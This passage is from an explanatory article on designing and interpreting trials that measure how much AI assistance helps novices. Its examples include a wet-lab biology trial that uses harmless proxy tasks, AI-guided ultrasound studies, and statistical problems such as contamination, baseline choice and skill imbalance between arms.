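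The researchers gave participants a goal and a success criterion for each task, but no protocol. Participants had to find a method, identify the equipment it needed and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as many times as they liked. However, both arms had a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether an AI could help someone set one up or obtain supplies.

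Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and the production of a virus that can't replicate by itself. The researchers decided in advance that the main outcome would be success at all three. The table combines their figures with those in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

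| Task | Internet arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet arm and four in the AI arm completed all the core tasks (p = 0.759). One more success in the AI arm would have made the rates almost identical, so the lower rate with AI is not evidence that the AI hindered people. With so few successes, the trial had too little statistical power to rule out a moderate benefit.

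The clearest difference was in cell culture, where the AI arm was 13.5 points ahead (p = 0.059), or 17.2 points ahead among participants who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025). The AI arm also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test, which can also detect harm, would roughly double both p-values, so even the smaller one would be about 0.05, on the borderline of significance.

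The rates for separate tasks can mislead, since participants could choose what to attempt and had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. More people in the AI arm reached virus production, which may account for part of that arm's 6-point lead on the task.

### How a strong internet baseline changes the reading

Most specialists had expected the AI to make a much larger difference. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Hong and colleagues report forecasts that 12% of the internet arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. The trial's planners had assumed rates of 18.8% and 40.4%.

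The planners predicted the internet arm's success rate almost exactly for cell culture (53%), but overestimated it for cloning (58.5% expected, 18% actual) and virus production (42% expected, 12% actual). The internet was therefore a strong baseline for cell culture and a weak one for the other two core tasks, which affects how to interpret the AI arm's results.

In cell culture, more than half the novices succeeded using the internet without an AI. The AI could therefore add at most 45 percentage points, and it added 13.5. The study had no unassisted arm, so the internet's contribution is unknown, but it was presumably large because participants began with no procedure. The modest uplift is compatible with the AI teaching cell culture well, since free videos may also teach it well. The same model might have shown a much larger uplift against an unassisted baseline.

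This can't explain the cloning result. With the internet arm at 18%, the AI had plenty of room to help, but the AI arm did no better. Participants with AI sent their first request for materials sooner than the internet arm did, but they requested the correct materials at a similar rate. One reason the AI arm did no better was that the models often gave incorrect advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, found this in the participants' transcripts. The finding suggests that a lack of hands-on know-how was not the only thing holding novices back.

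Both arms could use YouTube, and both ranked it as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The trial therefore compared people who had YouTube with people who had YouTube and an AI. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. The ranking only reflects participants' opinions, but it is a reason not to assume that an AI arm without videos would have done as well.

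Participants with AI made fewer web searches, so the AI partly replaced the internet for them. The measured uplift is what they gained from the AI minus whatever they lost by searching less. It could be small even if the AI's answers were good, because when a search would have found the same correct answer, getting it from the AI saves some time at most.

The internet arm's results are useful on their own. METR notes that specialists had disagreed sharply about what novices could do in a laboratory, and that the trial gave them a measured rate to work from. If a later model raised completion of the core tasks by 15 percentage points from the internet arm's 6.6%, it would more than triple the number of people who succeed. In the radio trial, the same 15-point gain would increase that number by half.

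### Writing a plan and carrying it out

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a much larger effect, but for a different outcome. Non-experts who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

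AISI gives this odds ratio of nearly five without the two groups' success rates, so we can't tell how many times as likely people with AI were to succeed. If 5% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, the odds ratio implies that about 20% of the AI group did, which is four times the rate. If half of the internet group did, it implies about 82% of the AI group, which is less than twice the rate.

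Participants in AISI's study wrote a protocol, whereas those in the Active Site trial had to produce living cells and assembled DNA. Someone asked to write a protocol can hand in a model's answer almost unchanged. AISI reports that models could generate feasible protocols by themselves from late 2024, so the study may largely have compared the model's writing with that of a non-expert using a browser.

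AISI's standard for a feasible protocol also applies to the written document. AISI scores AI-written protocols out of 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. It checked the scores by having some of the protocols tried in a laboratory. A good score is evidence that the instructions can work, presumably when trained people follow them, but it is weaker evidence that the person who submitted them could make them work.

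A novice can fail at any step of a good plan. If a protocol has ten steps and a novice gets each one right 90% of the time, the procedure will work on only about 35% of attempts. Repeated attempts help, but only if the novice has the time and materials for them and can tell what went wrong. On the other hand, an internet user who would fail a test of writing a protocol might still find one online and follow it.

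*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a similarly large effect on computer-based questions against an internet-only baseline. Novices with AI scored 27.7% on a test of virology troubleshooting, while novices with only the internet scored 5.1%. The questions, participants and models all differed from those in the Active Site trial, so subtracting one study's result from the other's would be meaningless. But both studies used the same kind of baseline, so the baseline alone can't explain why only one found a large effect.

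AISI also reports that, in its internal studies, novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. These studies come closer to measuring what people can do in practice. But AISI gives no success rates and describes no comparison group, so readers can't tell how many of those novices would have succeeded with a good video instead.

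### Evidence on newer models

Laboratory trials are slow compared with the pace of AI releases. METR reports that four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and that setting up the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year and using their results to check the faster computer-based tests. Active Site has said it intends to repeat its trial.

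In the meantime, researchers can test newer models' advice without recruiting anyone. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, published in November 2026, reports that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. A 2026 model recommended the right pieces of DNA and the right way to assemble them, after a mid-2025 model had gotten both wrong. If bad advice limited the AI arm's success at cloning, a repeat of the trial should show a larger uplift on that task. How much larger would still depend on whether novices could carry out the better advice.

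Developers have to make release decisions without waiting for such a repeat. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The card covers automated tests and tests run with people, but its summary does not specify what the help is measured against. The help could be a large gain over having no information or a smaller gain over using the internet. Only a gain over the internet would show that the release changes much for someone who is already online.

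Researchers could test a new model more cheaply by recruiting only an AI arm and comparing it with Active Site's internet arm from 2025, which would serve as what medical researchers call a historical control. This design needs half as many participants but gives up the benefits of random assignment. The new recruits might be more capable, the laboratory might be better organised, and more of the recruits would have used AI before. Any of these differences could produce a gain of 15 points. The 2025 results are more useful for planning a new trial than as a substitute for its control arm.

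### Contamination

Contamination occurs when people in the control arm use the AI they are supposed to do without. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that this is a bigger worry than in a drug trial, where control patients usually can't get the drug. Anyone with a phone can use an AI model. Information can also spread indirectly, which Paskov and colleagues call a spillover. For example, a participant with AI might tell a friend in the internet arm which joint to check.

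Both problems usually make the AI look less useful than it is. If a fifth of the radio trial's internet arm secretly used the AI and gained the full 15 points from it, that arm's success rate would rise from 30% to 33%, and the measured uplift would fall to 12 points. This is a problem for safety studies, because researchers who run a trial carelessly are more likely to conclude that a dangerous model adds little.

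Four people in Active Site's internet arm admitted to using AI, in no more than a quarter of their sessions. Even if all four had benefited as much as the AI arm did, the true gap in cell culture would be less than one point wider than the measured one, so contamination on that scale can't have hidden a large effect. But the AI use was self-reported in an exit survey, and people who broke the rules had some reason not to admit it.

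The practitioners suggested several remedies to Paskov and colleagues:

- block AI on the network, or issue restricted laptops;
- keep the arms apart by scheduling them at different times or recruiting from different places;
- monitor AI use in the control arm and remove people who break the rules;
- offer an amnesty after the trial, so that participants can admit to AI use without a penalty;
- design payments that reward people for following the rules.

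A bonus for success makes participants try harder, as people with a real goal would, but it also gives those in the control arm a reason to cheat.

Removing people who used a forbidden AI also makes the arms no longer comparable, because those people may be the ones who were struggling or the most resourceful ones. It seems safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and check whether the result changes without the rule-breakers, as Hong and colleagues did.

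Tight control also makes a trial less realistic. A one-day session in a locked-down room is easy to police, but it gives little evidence of what people could learn over two months at home. Longer, more natural trials give participants more chances to use an AI or talk to someone who does.

### When ordinary search includes AI

Even if nobody cheats, "internet only" becomes a less clear baseline each year, because search engines now answer many questions with an AI summary. Active Site's firewall blocked these summaries, so its internet arm used a version of the web that most people outside the trial no longer had. A firewall also can't remove web pages that people have written with AI.

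Evaluators can handle the AI built into search engines in two ways. They can block as much AI as possible in the control arm, which gives a clean comparison between AI and no AI, but fewer and fewer people search that way. Or they can let the control arm search as people normally do, with AI summaries. The trial then measures what a dedicated AI model adds to search that already includes AI, which is closer to what a new release would change.

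When the baseline is ordinary search, uplift can shrink even though the AI is as useful as ever. If AI search summaries improved until 40% of the radio trial's internet arm succeeded, while the AI arm stayed at 45%, uplift would fall from 15 points to 5. AI would then be helping people in both arms, but someone who saw only the two uplift figures might conclude that it had become less useful for building radios.

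Paskov and colleagues distinguish the comparison group within a study, which they call the control condition, from the reference point for comparing results between studies or over time. The word "baseline" is often used for both. A control arm with ordinary search can be right for a decision about next month's release and still be a poor reference point for a ten-year trend. For the trend, the radio trial's no-help arm is more useful because its 10% would not change when search engines did, and the AI arm would still be 35 points above it.

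Few research teams will pay for an unassisted arm in a laboratory trial. Those that don't can still publish the success rate in each arm, not just a ratio, and record which search features, websites and AI tools the control arm could use. Later readers can then see how much of a change in uplift came from the model and how much from the internet.

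## Comparing guided novices with trained experts

An evaluator can also compare people who have an AI with trained experts who work without one. Suppose the evaluators of the radio kit recruit professional repair technicians, who have the internet but no AI, and 90% of them build a working radio. Beginners with the AI succeed only 20% of the time, far below the technicians. If the beginners had matched them, a kit maker could have told customers that they didn't need to hire a technician. Neither result would show how much the AI contributed, because that depends on how often the same beginners succeed without it.

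Medical researchers have compared guided novices with trained experts several times in ultrasound, where software guides the novice's hand almost continuously. Some of the best-known trials did not include a group of unguided novices.

### Software that guides an ultrasound probe

To make an ultrasound image, an operator presses a handheld probe against the patient's body and moves it until the organ comes into view. A small change of angle can spoil the picture. Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* that certified sonographers study for at least two years.

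The guidance software recognises images and is not a language model. The lung program tested in *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues, 2025) shows the operator where on the chest to start, labels landmarks such as the ribs and diaphragm on the live picture, and displays a meter that rises as the picture improves. It records a clip automatically once the picture is good enough. If this hasn't happened after 60 seconds, the operator can save the best clip so far. The heart software in Trost and colleagues' trial also shows which way to move the probe, with an oval for the probe's current position and an arrow for the target.

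Such software decides where to move the probe and when to stop, judgements that normally take experience. The operator still has to make the movements but doesn't have to think up questions, so elicitation skill matters much less than with a chat window.

### Nurses and sonographers

The best-known early trial is by Narang, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms*. Eight nurses who had never used ultrasound took a short course and then scanned the hearts of 240 patients at two American hospitals, guided by a program called Caption Guidance. Sonographers scanned the same patients without the guidance. A blinded panel of experts judged whether each scan was good enough to answer certain questions by eye. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, 98.8%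 of the nurses' scans were adequate for judging the size and function of the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber) and any fluid around the heart, and 92.5% were adequate for judging the size of the right ventricle.

The review points out that the panel assessed images and did not measure diagnostic accuracy or patient outcomes. The nurses matched one part of an expert's job, but a cardiologist still had to interpret the images.

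Trost and colleagues repeated the design with different software in Bordeaux and New York. Eight nurses had half a day of training, practised on up to nine patients each, and then scanned 30 patients each. Seven cardiologists and sonographers scanned the same 240 patients without guidance. Five other cardiologists reviewed every scan without knowing who had made it. They judged all the nurses' and experts' scans adequate on the four main questions, which covered the same features as the 2021 trial.

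A test that everyone passes can't show which group is better, but the groups did differ on harder questions. For example, 98.3% of the experts' scans were good enough to judge the size of the inferior vena cava, a large vein that returns blood to the heart, compared with 78.3% of the nurses'. So with the same software and patients, guided novices can match experts on a lenient standard and fall well short on a stricter one.

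In the trial, the software saved 67% of the nurses' clips automatically, and 99.7% of those were of diagnostic quality. The nurses saved 11% manually, and 40.5% of those were of diagnostic quality. They presumably saved clips by hand when the software could not find a good view, so these would have been the hardest views. The guidance was also available throughout. For both reasons, the 40.5% figure does not measure how well the nurses would have performed without the AI.

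Trost and colleagues acknowledge that their trial had no novices scanning without guidance, and they suggest adding that condition to measure what the AI contributes. They cite earlier research in which unassisted novices needed more training and produced worse images. Some benefit from the guidance is therefore likely, but how much it helped these nurses is unknown. The software's maker, DESKi, supported the trial and employed several of the researchers.

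### Lung scans by "nonexperts"

The lung study took place at four sites in the second half of 2023. Each of 176 patients with shortness of breath had one scan by a health worker using the software and another by a trained expert without it. Five experts reviewed the images remotely, without knowing who had taken them. Baloescu and colleagues report that 98.3% of the health workers' scans were of diagnostic quality (confidence interval 95.1% to 99.4%). The rate for scans by trained experts differed by 1.7 percentage points (confidence interval −1.6 to 5.0), so a gap much larger than five points in either direction is unlikely.

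Some of the health workers were more experienced than the study's title suggests. In a supplement, Baloescu and colleagues list 12 nurses, three medical assistants, a phlebotomist, a pharmacy technician and four physicians with previous experience of lung ultrasound. The physicians made 38 of the 176 scans.

Leaving out the physicians would barely change the comparison with experts. Only three scans by health workers fell short, and even if the 17 non-physicians made all three of those, 135 of their 138 scans (98%) were good enough. Including physicians matters more when estimating what the software added, because people who already knew lung ultrasound might have done just as well without it.

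The non-physicians had a 30-minute talk, two and a half hours of supervised practice with the software, and a test on three people. Baloescu and colleagues concede that, after this training, the non-physicians may not represent the average novice. That hardly matters to a hospital without enough sonographers, because it could train its own nurses the same way. The study is good evidence that those nurses would produce usable lung images with this software. Nobody tested what images the non-physicians would produce after similar training on an ordinary ultrasound machine.

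### A trial with unguided novices

Chiu, Lin and colleagues (2023) did include unguided novices in *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices in Performing Focused Assessment*. They randomly assigned 30 nurses, nurse practitioners and emergency medical technicians who had never performed an ultrasound scan to work with or without guidance software that the team had developed. Each person scanned the same 10 healthy volunteers and had three minutes per volunteer to find one view, of a space beside the liver where fluid can collect after an injury. Three experts, all co-authors, rated the clips.

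With guidance, 84% of clips were acceptable for clinical use, compared with 68% without it, so the guidance added 16 percentage points. A trial with only guided operators would have shown the 84% but not that complete beginners could reach 68% on their own.

Tian and Pearl's limits, which the radio trial used earlier, imply here that between 19% and 38% of the acceptable guided clips needed the guidance. The same calculation is impossible for the lung study because nobody knows the unguided rate.

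Chiu and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 3.82 after adjusting for the operators' years of work and the volunteers' body mass index. This can make the benefit sound larger than it was, since 84% is only about 1.2 times 68%. The 300 clips came from just 30 operators, so the estimate is less certain than it would be with 300 independent clips. The trial measures what the guidance added for one fairly simple view, but it can't show how close the guided operators came to professional performance, because no experts scanned the volunteers.

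### How much the training could explain

The effects of training and guidance are hard to separate when every novice in a trial gets both. In Trost and colleagues' trial, the nurses' success rates were already high for their first ten patients, so practice during the trial can't explain much of the result. But the half-day of teaching and the practice patients before the trial might.

A trial of guidance as a teaching tool gives some idea of what practice can do. In *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*, Kumar, Baum and colleagues (2025) lent portable ultrasound devices to 38 hospital doctors in training for two weeks. They assigned the devices at random, and half had guidance software. At the end, everyone scanned the same person on a different device without the guidance.

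| | Guided practice | Unguided practice |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for five heart views, before | 239 seconds | 264 seconds |
| Median time for five heart views, after | 151 seconds | 267 seconds |
| Median image quality out of 25, before | 13 | 11 |
| Median image quality out of 25, after | 15 | 11 |

The doctors who had practised with the guidance were faster and made better images even when they later worked without it. So when guided novices do well in a test, some of their success may come from skill they gained while training with the software, and they might keep part of that success if the software were switched off. The AI would still have contributed to that skill, but through the earlier training rather than by directing the probe during the test.

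The doctors without guidance did not improve at all, but they used their devices only about five times each, without supervision or feedback, so their result does not show that practice alone achieves nothing. The operators in the lung study had hours of supervised practice, which could have improved their skills much more. The two groups in Kumar and colleagues' study also differed by chance at the start, when the guided group failed to find 18 views and the unguided group four. Five of the 38 doctors missed the final test.

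Lung scanning may also be easier to learn than heart scanning. Baloescu and colleagues explain that an operator looks for landmarks across zones of the lung and does not have to find exact planes through a complicated three-dimensional organ. If the trained health workers in their study could have made usable scans 95% of the time on an ordinary machine, the software added about three percentage points. If they could have done so only 68% of the time, like the unguided beginners in Chiu and colleagues' trial, it added about 30. The comparison with experts would give the same result in both cases.

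Researchers who add a group of unguided novices must decide how to train them. They could train everyone with the software and then switch it off for half of them, which would isolate the effect of live guidance on people with identical practice. But those who lost the software might do badly because they had learned to rely on it. Or they could give the unguided group the same number of hours of ordinary ultrasound teaching. This would compare two complete ways of preparing a nurse, which would probably be more useful to a hospital choosing between them.

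### Cooking and first aid with a headset

Bellos and colleagues' headset study had unguided participants but no experts, so it provides an estimate of what the guidance added, which the comparisons with experts do not. First attempts succeeded 20% of the time with no instructions and 70% of the time with the AI, a difference of 50 percentage points.

The estimate is very uncertain. Bellos and colleagues give percentages without the underlying counts. If the order of conditions had been balanced, there would have been 16 first attempts in each condition, but no whole number of successes out of 16 equals 20% or 70%, so the groups must have been unequal or some sessions must be missing. If the two rates were 2 out of 10 and 7 out of 10, the p-value for the difference would be 0.07.

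Each student repeated every task, so the study also offers some evidence about learning. Students working without instructions succeeded 67% of the time if they had started with the AI and 50% of the time if they had started with printed steps. Both rates are far above the 20% on first attempts, and having done the task before could account for much of the rise. The AI may have taught students more than the printed steps did, but a 17-point difference in so small a study is weak evidence for that.

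Students with the AI also took longer on their first attempt, averaging 187 seconds compared with 106 seconds for those with no instructions. Some of the benefit may have come from working more slowly and carefully, so a printed sheet telling people to check each step might have produced part of it.

Two annotators with engineering backgrounds judged success from video recordings, on which they could presumably see who was wearing a headset. Their judgement is good enough for a cup of tea, but a medic should judge whether a tourniquet would stop a soldier's bleeding. The study also did not compare the students with medics. The results suggest that the whole system was better than paper instructions for these students, but they do not show that a student with a headset could replace someone trained in battlefield first aid.

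### Three groups on the same cases

To answer both questions, a trial needs guided novices, unguided novices and experts, all working on the same cases. The difference between the two novice groups shows what the guidance added, and the difference between guided novices and experts shows how much of a gap in performance remains.

Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice*, came close to this design. Their 14 novices, mostly first-year doctors in emergency medicine, had 20 minutes of teaching. Ten second- and third-year colleagues served as experienced users, although they were not yet experts. Everyone scanned the same three people's hearts with and without AI guidance, in random order. Three doctors who did not know when the AI had been on then checked whether the images met certain criteria.

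| Images that met the criterion | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experienced without AI | Experienced with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All essential structures visible | 59% | 57% | 67% | 87% |
| Correct imaging plane | 17% | 26% | 37% | 60% |
| Proper probe placement | 39% | 43% | 73% | 73% |

Suppose the researchers had tested only guided novices and experienced doctors working without AI, as in the comparisons with experts. They would have found 57% and 67% for the visibility of essential structures, a difference that is not statistically significant with so few images. They could then have reported that guided novices performed about as well as experienced doctors. But unguided novices reached 59%, so the AI did not account for the guided novices' performance.

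Lenning and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier study, in which 43% of the images novices made with AI showed recognisable structures. The study had no condition without AI, so readers could not tell whether 43% was an improvement.

The trial was too small to rule out some benefit for novices, and they did nine points better on the correct imaging plane with the AI. They also took much longer with it, a median of 136 seconds compared with 75 without it. Lenning and colleagues suspect that their novices lacked the hand skills to act on the advice. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant* reports a similar test on the part of the abdomen that includes Chiu and colleagues' view. In that test, the AI slowed both novices and experienced trainees and did not significantly change the quality of either group's images. Chiu and colleagues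 had found a 16-point benefit with other software, so a result for one guidance program may not hold for another.

With all three groups, an evaluator can calculate how much of the gap between novices and experts the AI closes. In the radio trial, the AI raises beginners' success rate from 10% to 20%, which closes an eighth of the 80-point gap between them and the technicians. It raises handy people's rate from 50% to 70%, which closes half of their 40-point gap. The fraction is unreliable when unguided novices are already close to the experts, because one or two successes more or less can change it greatly.

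Reading lung images, which takes no skill with the probe, provides a rough real example. In *Clinical benefit of AI-assisted lung ultrasound in a resource-limited intensive care unit*, beginners interpreted 68.7% of clips correctly and experts 95.0%. *Advances in bedside imaging*, a review, reports that AI tools raised non-experts' accuracy in critical care from 68.1% to 93.4%. If 95% is also a fair standard for the cases in the review, the AI closed about 25 points of the 27-point gap between non-experts and experts.

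Using the same cases for both groups matters because some cases are much harder than others. In Trost and colleagues' trial, the nurses' images of the inferior vena cava were adequate for 86% of patients with a body mass index below 25 but only 74% of those with obesity. If one group scanned slimmer patients, it could look more skilled than it was.

The guided and unguided novices should ideally be different people, assigned at random. When the same person works with and without guidance, skill learned with it can carry over to the unguided attempts and make the AI look less useful. Lenning and colleagues randomised the order of the guided and unguided scans to limit this problem, but acknowledge that participants may have remembered where to put the probe on their second scan.

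Adding the missing group to a comparison with experts means one more scan for each patient. The nurses in Trost and colleagues' trial took about 24 minutes per scan, so the extra scan would be a burden for people who are ill. Researchers could instead ask a randomly chosen third of the patients to have it. The trial could then still estimate what the guidance added, though less precisely.

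## Differences in skill, at the task and at using AI

In a large trial, random assignment makes the average skill of participants about equal across arms. In a small trial, chance can put most of the skilled people in one arm, and an evaluator may mistake their skill for an effect of the AI. Skill at using AI, by contrast, matters only in the arm that has an AI, and evaluators have to decide whether a participant's poor questions should count against the model.

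### How chance can mislead

Suppose the radio trial has only ten participants, three of them handy, and randomly assigns five to the AI arm and five to the internet arm. There is a one in six chance that all three handy people land in the same arm. The table shows the expected success rates for each possible split, assuming beginners succeed 10% of the time without the AI and 20% with it, while handy people succeed 50% of the time without it and 70% with it.

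| Handy people in AI arm | Handy people in internet arm | Probability | AI arm succeeds | Internet arm succeeds | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 in 12 | 50% | 10% | +40 points |
| 2 | 1 | 5 in 12 | 40% | 18% | +22 points |
| 1 | 2 | 5 in 12 | 30% | 26% | +4 points |
| 0 | 3 | 1 in 12 | 20% | 34% | −14 points |

The AI's true average effect on these ten people is 13 points. Depending on the result of the lottery, the same AI can appear three times as useful as it is, or even harmful, even if luck plays no part in the soldering.

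The reversal in the last row can also happen in a less extreme form. If 70% of the AI arm are beginners but only 30% of the internet arm are, the AI arm succeeds 35% of the time and the internet arm 38%. The AI helps both kinds of people, yet the arm that has it does worse, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox.

The error equals the imbalance in skill multiplied by the difference that skill makes to the success rate. Here the share of handy people differs by 40 percentage points between the arms, and handy people are on average 45 points more likely to succeed, so the error is 18 points. Subtracting this from the AI's true effect of 15 points gives a measured effect of −3 points.

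With ten people in each arm, and equal numbers of beginners and handy people overall, random assignment produces an imbalance at least this large about 18% of the time. With 100 in each arm, it almost never does. One arm will typically get 53 or 54 handy people instead of 50, which moves the measured effect by about three points.

A properly calculated confidence interval already allows for chance imbalances between arms, because it reflects how much results vary from one random assignment to another. Such imbalances are therefore no reason to distrust random assignment. But the interval doesn't account for the imbalance in a particular assignment, so an evaluator who can see that one arm got most of the handy people should use that information.

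### Correcting for skill at the task

Correcting for skill requires measuring it, preferably before the trial starts, because a later measurement can pick up effects of the AI itself. If participants rated their own skill halfway through the session, those the AI had helped might rate themselves higher, and adjusting for the ratings would remove part of the effect the trial is meant to measure. In a pretest for the radio kit, everyone might solder a test joint, though a pretest also gives beginners some practice.

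With the pretest results, the evaluator can randomly assign the handy people and the beginners separately, which is called stratified assignment. In the ten-person trial, this rules out the splits that put all three handy people together. The expected result is still either 22 points or 4, because three people can't be divided equally between two arms. Stratified assignment also can't balance many characteristics at once. Three yes-or-no characteristics make eight combinations, so a ten-person trial would have only about one person in each.

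After the trial, covariate adjustment compares participants of similar skill across groups. In the lopsided trial with results of 35% and 38%, the evaluator would find that the AI added 10 percentage points among beginners and 20 among handy people. Averaging these for an equal mix gives the correct effect of 15 points.

The calculation works this well only if the pretest sorts people correctly. If the practice joint put one person in five in the wrong category, adjusting for its results would give an effect of about 3 points, which is better than −3 but still far from 15. Adjustment also doesn't correct for differences in patience, eyesight or anything else that nobody measured. It fails altogether if all the handy people are in one arm, because the other arm has nobody to compare them with. And researchers who choose what to adjust for after seeing the results can often get the answer they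 want, so they should publish their choice beforehand.

When each participant does several tasks, researchers can estimate skill from the results themselves. Hong and colleagues did this in an analysis added after the trial, using participant-level random effects. Their statistical model assumed that each person had an unobserved ability that affected all five tasks, so someone who succeeded at pipetting, cell culture and cloning would get a high estimate. This keeps the analysis from treating five results from one talented person as if they came from five people. Including individual abilities made the model much better at predicting results, so participants evidently differed a lot. Part of the improvement, however, may arise because participants had to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production. The overall estimate of the AI's effect was broadly similar with or without individual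 abilities in the model.

Random effects can't correct for a random assignment that happens to put abler people in one arm. If everyone in the AI arm does well, the statistical model can't separate their ability from the AI's contribution, because nobody in that arm worked without the AI.

### Using each person as their own comparison

In a crossover design, each participant works both with and without the AI, so each person's skill is present in both conditions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used this kind of design with ten people, most of them with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered written biology questions over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. The design suited the task because each question was new, but anything they learned about biology from an AI could still help them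 on later questions without one.

In the same study, another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked either only with AI or only without it. About 15 of them did each task. On a long virology design task, those with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. Everyone had received the key research paper, which may explain why the AI did not help. But with seven or eight people in each condition, one or two strong programmers could also account for the gap.

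A crossover works badly for the radio kit because someone who has built the radio once knows how to build it again. Having half the participants start with the AI and half without it solves this problem only if both groups learn equally from their first attempt. They would not if, for example, a first attempt with the internet raised a beginner's chance of success on the second attempt by 30 points and a first attempt with the AI raised it by 40.

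| | First attempt | Second attempt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners while using the AI | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Beginners while using the internet only | 10% | 50% | 30% |

The measured effect is 5 points, half the true effect on first attempts. People learned more from the AI, but they also used that knowledge when working without it, so in the crossover it counted toward the internet's results. Medical researchers handle a similar problem by waiting for a drug to leave the body before they start the next treatment. Waiting is less practical here because there is no predictable time by which people forget how to build a radio.

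Evaluators could use two different kits of equal difficulty, but most of what a beginner learns, such as how to make a good joint, would carry over to the second kit. They could also analyse only the first attempts, but that would make the study an ordinary trial with separate arms.

### What Active Site measured

Hong and colleagues collected more information about their participants than most trials do. Four fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields. On a biology experience survey scored out of 30, 84% scored 10 or less. They averaged about 115 on a test of nonverbal reasoning, which asks people to complete visual patterns and has a general average of 100. They were novices in the laboratory but mostly capable students, and a less able group might have succeeded less often with or without an AI.

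The researchers gave the surveys at the fifth session and the reasoning test at the end of the trial, so neither was a true pretest. Eight weeks of using an AI probably don't change how well someone completes visual patterns. But only 127 of the 153 participants took the test, and people who left early were presumably less likely to take it.

The researchers held separate lotteries for the morning and afternoon sessions so that each had enough workstations, but they did not stratify by skill. The arms were still similar. Biology experience averaged 4.4 in the internet arm and 5.0 in the AI arm. The most noticeable difference was in education: 12 people in the AI arm and only three in the internet arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. A gap like this is likely to appear by chance when researchers compare dozens of characteristics. Even if a degree raised a person's chance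 of success at cell culture by 20 points, the imbalance would explain only about 2 points of the AI arm's 13.5-point lead.

Reasoning ability predicted success at cell culture. In the internet arm, each additional standard deviation in reasoning score (about 12 or 13 points) was associated with 1.95 times the odds of success (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.44). If someone with an average score had a 60% chance of success, someone one standard deviation higher would have about a 75% chance. That difference is about as large as the one between having the AI and not having it.

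The researchers also looked for moderators, characteristics that change how much the AI helps. They could do this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. The table gives the odds ratio for each standard deviation increase in a characteristic in each arm. A ratio below 1 in the last column would mean that the AI helped people with high scores less than people with low scores.

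| Characteristic | Internet arm | AI arm | AI arm ÷ internet arm (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 1.95 | 1.84 | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) |
| Biology experience | 1.21 | 0.82 | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) |
| Previous AI experience, self-reported | 1.35 | 0.78 | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) |
| YouTube searches during the trial | 1.62 | 1.08 | 0.66 (0.27 to 1.65) |

None of the ratios in the last column differs significantly from 1. The association between reasoning and success was almost the same in the two arms (1.95 and 1.84). It was statistically significant in the internet arm and just short of significance in the AI arm, but this does not show that the AI made reasoning ability less important.

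### Why the search for moderators was inconclusive

The intervals are too wide to show that skill makes no difference to how much the AI helps. The results are compatible with the AI's odds ratio falling by more than half, or more than doubling, with each standard deviation of reasoning. The radio trial's interval would also be too wide. With 100 people in each arm, the 10-point gap between the AI's effect on handy people and on beginners would have a confidence interval from about −13 to 33 points. The trial would detect the gap only about 13% of the time.

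More participants would not necessarily help Hong and colleagues find moderators, because they tested whether participants' traits changed the AI's effect on the odds of success. In the radio trial, the AI's odds ratio is almost the same for beginners and handy people, so a test of odds would find almost no difference in the AI's effect even with thousands of participants. An evaluator who wants to know how many more people will succeed should look at the percentage-point increase in each group's success rate.

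The participants also differed too little in experience for a good test of its effect. A trial that admits only novices can compare people who have used a pipette a few times with people who never have, but it can't show how the AI would affect someone with five years in a laboratory.

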